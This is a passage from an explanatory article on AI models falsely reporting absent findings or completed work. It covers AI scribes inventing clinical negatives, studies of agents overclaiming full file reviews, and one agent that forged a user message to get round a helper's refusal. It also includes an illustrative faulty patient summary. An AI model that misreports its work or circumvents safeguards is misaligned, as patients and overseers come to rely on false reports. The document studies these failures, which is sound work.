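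"I found no X" is also a claim about the writer's work, so it is false if the writer skipped the last page, even if that page contains no X. "I did not check" is the only honest one of the four sentences when a file wouldn't open, though it looks like the least useful.

### Rewriting a faulty report

Suppose a hospital asks a model to summarize the man's records for the doctor who takes over his care. The records consist of the emergency note and an ambulance sheet, and the sheet won't open. A faulty summary might read:

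> I reviewed all the records. The patient is a 42-year-old man with cough, fever and pneumonia. He has no chest pain, hemoptysis or leg swelling. His blood tests were normal. He has no known allergies.

Of these negatives, only the absence of chest pain comes from the note. The model made up the other four statements of absence or normality, which look exactly like the real one. It also changed "possible pneumonia" to pneumonia and reported reading a file that it never opened. The line about allergies may be the most dangerous, because a man with suspected pneumonia is likely to get an antibiotic.

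A better version would be:

> I read the emergency department note in full but could not open the ambulance sheet. The note describes two days of cough and a fever of 38.6 °C. The patient denies chest pain. The doctor saw a hazy area on the chest X-ray and wrote "possible pneumonia". The doctor also sent blood tests, but the note has no results. The note does not mention allergies, hemoptysis or leg swelling. I suggest asking about allergies before prescribing an antibiotic, and about hemoptysis and leg swelling if you suspect a lung clot.

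This is more than three times as long, which is a drawback. If the doctor has time to read only two lines, the model should still mention the unopened file and the missing allergy information, and leave out the details of the cough.

### Invented negatives in AI-drafted notes

Some doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to sign. *One note in three* reports an audit of three commercial scribes. The researchers collected 565 notes by running 142 consultations through the scribes, including recordings of real doctors with actors as patients. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important ones, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The 618 possible errors that survived were in 31.3% of the notes.

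Four of the groups they fell into concern things that nobody said or did.

| Type of error | Errors counted | Consultations | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patient's account written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | A note on a telephone call reported examination findings. |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The patient still had to arrange an ECG, but the note recorded one that day. |
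| Advice never given, or negative answers to questions nobody asked | 20 | 8 | The doctor asked if a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded the explanation as given in this visit. |
| Swelling or redness wrongly denied | 16 | 4 | A patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found them swollen and red, but the note recorded both signs as denied. |

In one telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The scribe still wrote an examination section that described the patient's rash.

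These counts don't show how often scribes invent a negative. The search could count one error several times, and the 42 invented examinations represent about 13 distinct errors. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the 142 consultations took place remotely, so they had no total from which to calculate a rate.

Even the overall figure of 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. On a sample of 115 notes, the panel found errors in 27.8%. One of the panel's models found errors in 96.5% when the researchers gave it a more lenient instruction, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Two clinicians also looked at 13 candidates the panel had rejected, some of them as matters of documentation convention, and judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests 31.3% is a low estimate. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these checks, so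 they may have been inclined to agree that a flagged item was wrong.

Other studies have found similar errors, though none gives a rate for invented negatives.

- *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also uses video, on simulated interviews about patients' medicines. It got only 46 of 2,160 items wrong (2%), but in one of these it turned an allergy to prawns into a false denial, "nil known".
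- In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen the scribe make things up. Their examples included drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status that nobody had discussed. The figure is a share of staff, so it could be high even if few notes were affected.
- *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists reviewers' comments on summaries by a GPT model. The model once reported a scan as normal when it was not. In 15 cases it filled in words that somebody had blacked out of the original note, for example with "headache". Ordinary notes have no blacked-out words, but the error is another case of a model filling a gap that it should have reported.

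Notes written by people are also imperfect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Neither this paper nor the audit of scribes shows whether AI-drafted notes contain more invented negatives than human ones.

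### Whether a second model can catch the errors

Companies often have a second model, called a judge, compare the note with the transcript. When judges can compare a flawed note with a correct copy, they are much better at spotting added or altered content than omissions. A hospital has no correct copy, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also measured how well judges do with a single note.

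| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged complete notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of four judges that gave a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Two judges that gave a yes/no verdict on completeness | 40–42% | 32% |
| List the facts in the transcript, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The judges in the top two rows hardly distinguished notes with an omission from complete ones, but they had no reasoning mode and could write only short answers, so stronger settings might do better. Making a list first helped, but this method still missed most of the flawed notes and also failed when the missing fact survived somewhere else in the note. Doctors miss many omissions as well. In a study the paper cites, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients, roughly the same share as for factual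 errors.

Invented negatives should be easier to catch than omissions. When a scribe adds a false "denies hemoptysis", a judge can search the transcript for the question and the answer. In the audit of scribes, the panel confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions, partly because a fabrication is simpler to prove. This check requires keeping the transcript, because a judge can't tell from the finished note alone whether the doctor asked.

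### Agents that report work they did not do

Agents are models that carry out long tasks by taking actions such as opening files and running programs. At the end they write a report, which may be all the user reads. "I reviewed every file and found no other problems" is a claim of absence that is justified only if the agent did review every file.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such claims are true. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security check of a billing service or a review of mathematical proofs. Each task's files fitted into every model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers compared this report with a log of what the agent had read. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file appeared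 in the log.

The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The table shows what they reported in those runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
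| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok usually didn't report that its review was incomplete, and a user who has asked for a review of every file will probably assume that every file was reviewed. A test that counted only explicit false claims would miss these omissions and make Grok look like the most honest model. When omissions are counted too, Grok misled users in 76% of its incomplete runs and Claude Opus 5 in 59%.

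The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but users of the agents that admitted a gap knew somebody still had to check the files.

Requiring an agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents made reviews more complete but did not make reports more honest. When these reviews were still incomplete, the agent hid this in its report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A main agent that passes on another agent's "no problems found" should name that agent as the source, just as a doctor's summary should name the note it relies on.

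These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. A language model also sorted the reports into categories, though it was given the log's list of unopened files.

AI companies also measure this, and their figures can be very different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often, during training, the model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On a set of tasks shared with earlier models, the rate was 0.18%, down from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. In OverclaimBench, the test by Smyth and colleagues, agents falsely claimed a full review in 35.9% of all runs. Much of the gap probably comes from how the rates were measured. Anthropic's detector flags only clear-cut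 cases across many kinds of task, while OverclaimBench consists of five tasks chosen because agents tend to cut corners on them. The models also differ, since OverclaimBench didn't include Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated test sessions per model, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and scored "false completion claims", meaning claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. Mythos 5.1 made fewer of them than earlier models. Models may behave differently in such tests than in real use, though. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 35% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness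 changes the results, or in which direction.

### Misreading, carelessness and deception

A false report can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

Some agents run a check and misread the result. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a database task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after a test entry succeeded in the moment before the fault came back. When the researchers let repairs last, all 17 runs fixed the fault and reported it correctly. A second test a minute later would have shown that the fault was back, and a good report would have included when the agent tested and how often.

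An agent can also run a check on the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 56 claims in which agents treated a partial result as proof that the software worked. In one case, a plugin had started up correctly, but only with a mock client, a stand-in for the program it was supposed to work with. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes an agent that replaced a test configuration file so that the tests ran on substitute code, which showed nothing about the original. Neither paper shows how often agents make such false claims, because the first breaks down claims already found to be unfaithful and the second left most claims of successful verification unaudited.

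The agents in *AgentSWE* (2026) seem to lean towards claiming success. The record contradicted nine of their reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. Random slips would presumably go both ways. Carelessness is still a likely explanation when an agent reports a check without making sure that it ran. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the right output on both test cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run, perhaps because of a last edit.

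That lean still doesn't prove deception. Proof requires evidence that the agent had the truth available and made the false claim to influence somebody. Anthropic describes a case that comes much closer. A helper agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Claude Fable 5.1 noted the reason for the refusal in its reasoning, then started a new helper with a message written as if the user had sent it, claiming to have written the review personally. The user had typed only "post". A safety system blocked the command, and Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

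Smyth and colleagues compare only the report with the log, so they don't judge intent. Their agents had the evidence in front of them, which rules out simple ignorance, but a careless agent and a deceptive one would get the same score. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could produce false claims without any plan to deceive, though they tested neither. Graders who see only the report may reward a convincing claim of success over an honest admission of failure. Or the training tasks may be so easy that agents always finish them and never learn to say "done" only when the work is finished.

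They point out that OpenAI had tried to fix the problem in its earlier model o3 by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

Whatever the cause, software, rather than the agent, can write part of the report. The log already shows which files the agent opened, so a script can print "Opened 41 of 60 files" above the agent's summary. It should also count lines, because in 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the text. These counts would catch an agent that skipped files, but not one that misunderstood a file it read.

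### Guessing from memory

Models also differ in how readily they admit that they don't know a fact. Anthropic measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that a model has to answer without looking anything up. Each answer counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. To see how readily a model guesses, take the questions it didn't answer correctly and work out the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

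guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + abstentions)

A guessing rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose two invented models each get 100 questions.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Guessing rate | Correct minus incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Model B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | 40 |

Model A gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones than the other model, so the two tie on correct minus incorrect answers, the net score that Anthropic reports for its own models on this test. On that score, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the older Mythos 5, within the margin of error, because it abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

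AA-Omniscience tests a model's memory rather than its reading. A model that answers "not mentioned" about hemoptysis is describing a note it can read in full, not admitting a gap in its own knowledge. A good score on the test therefore doesn't show that a model would avoid writing "no hemoptysis" in the man's summary.
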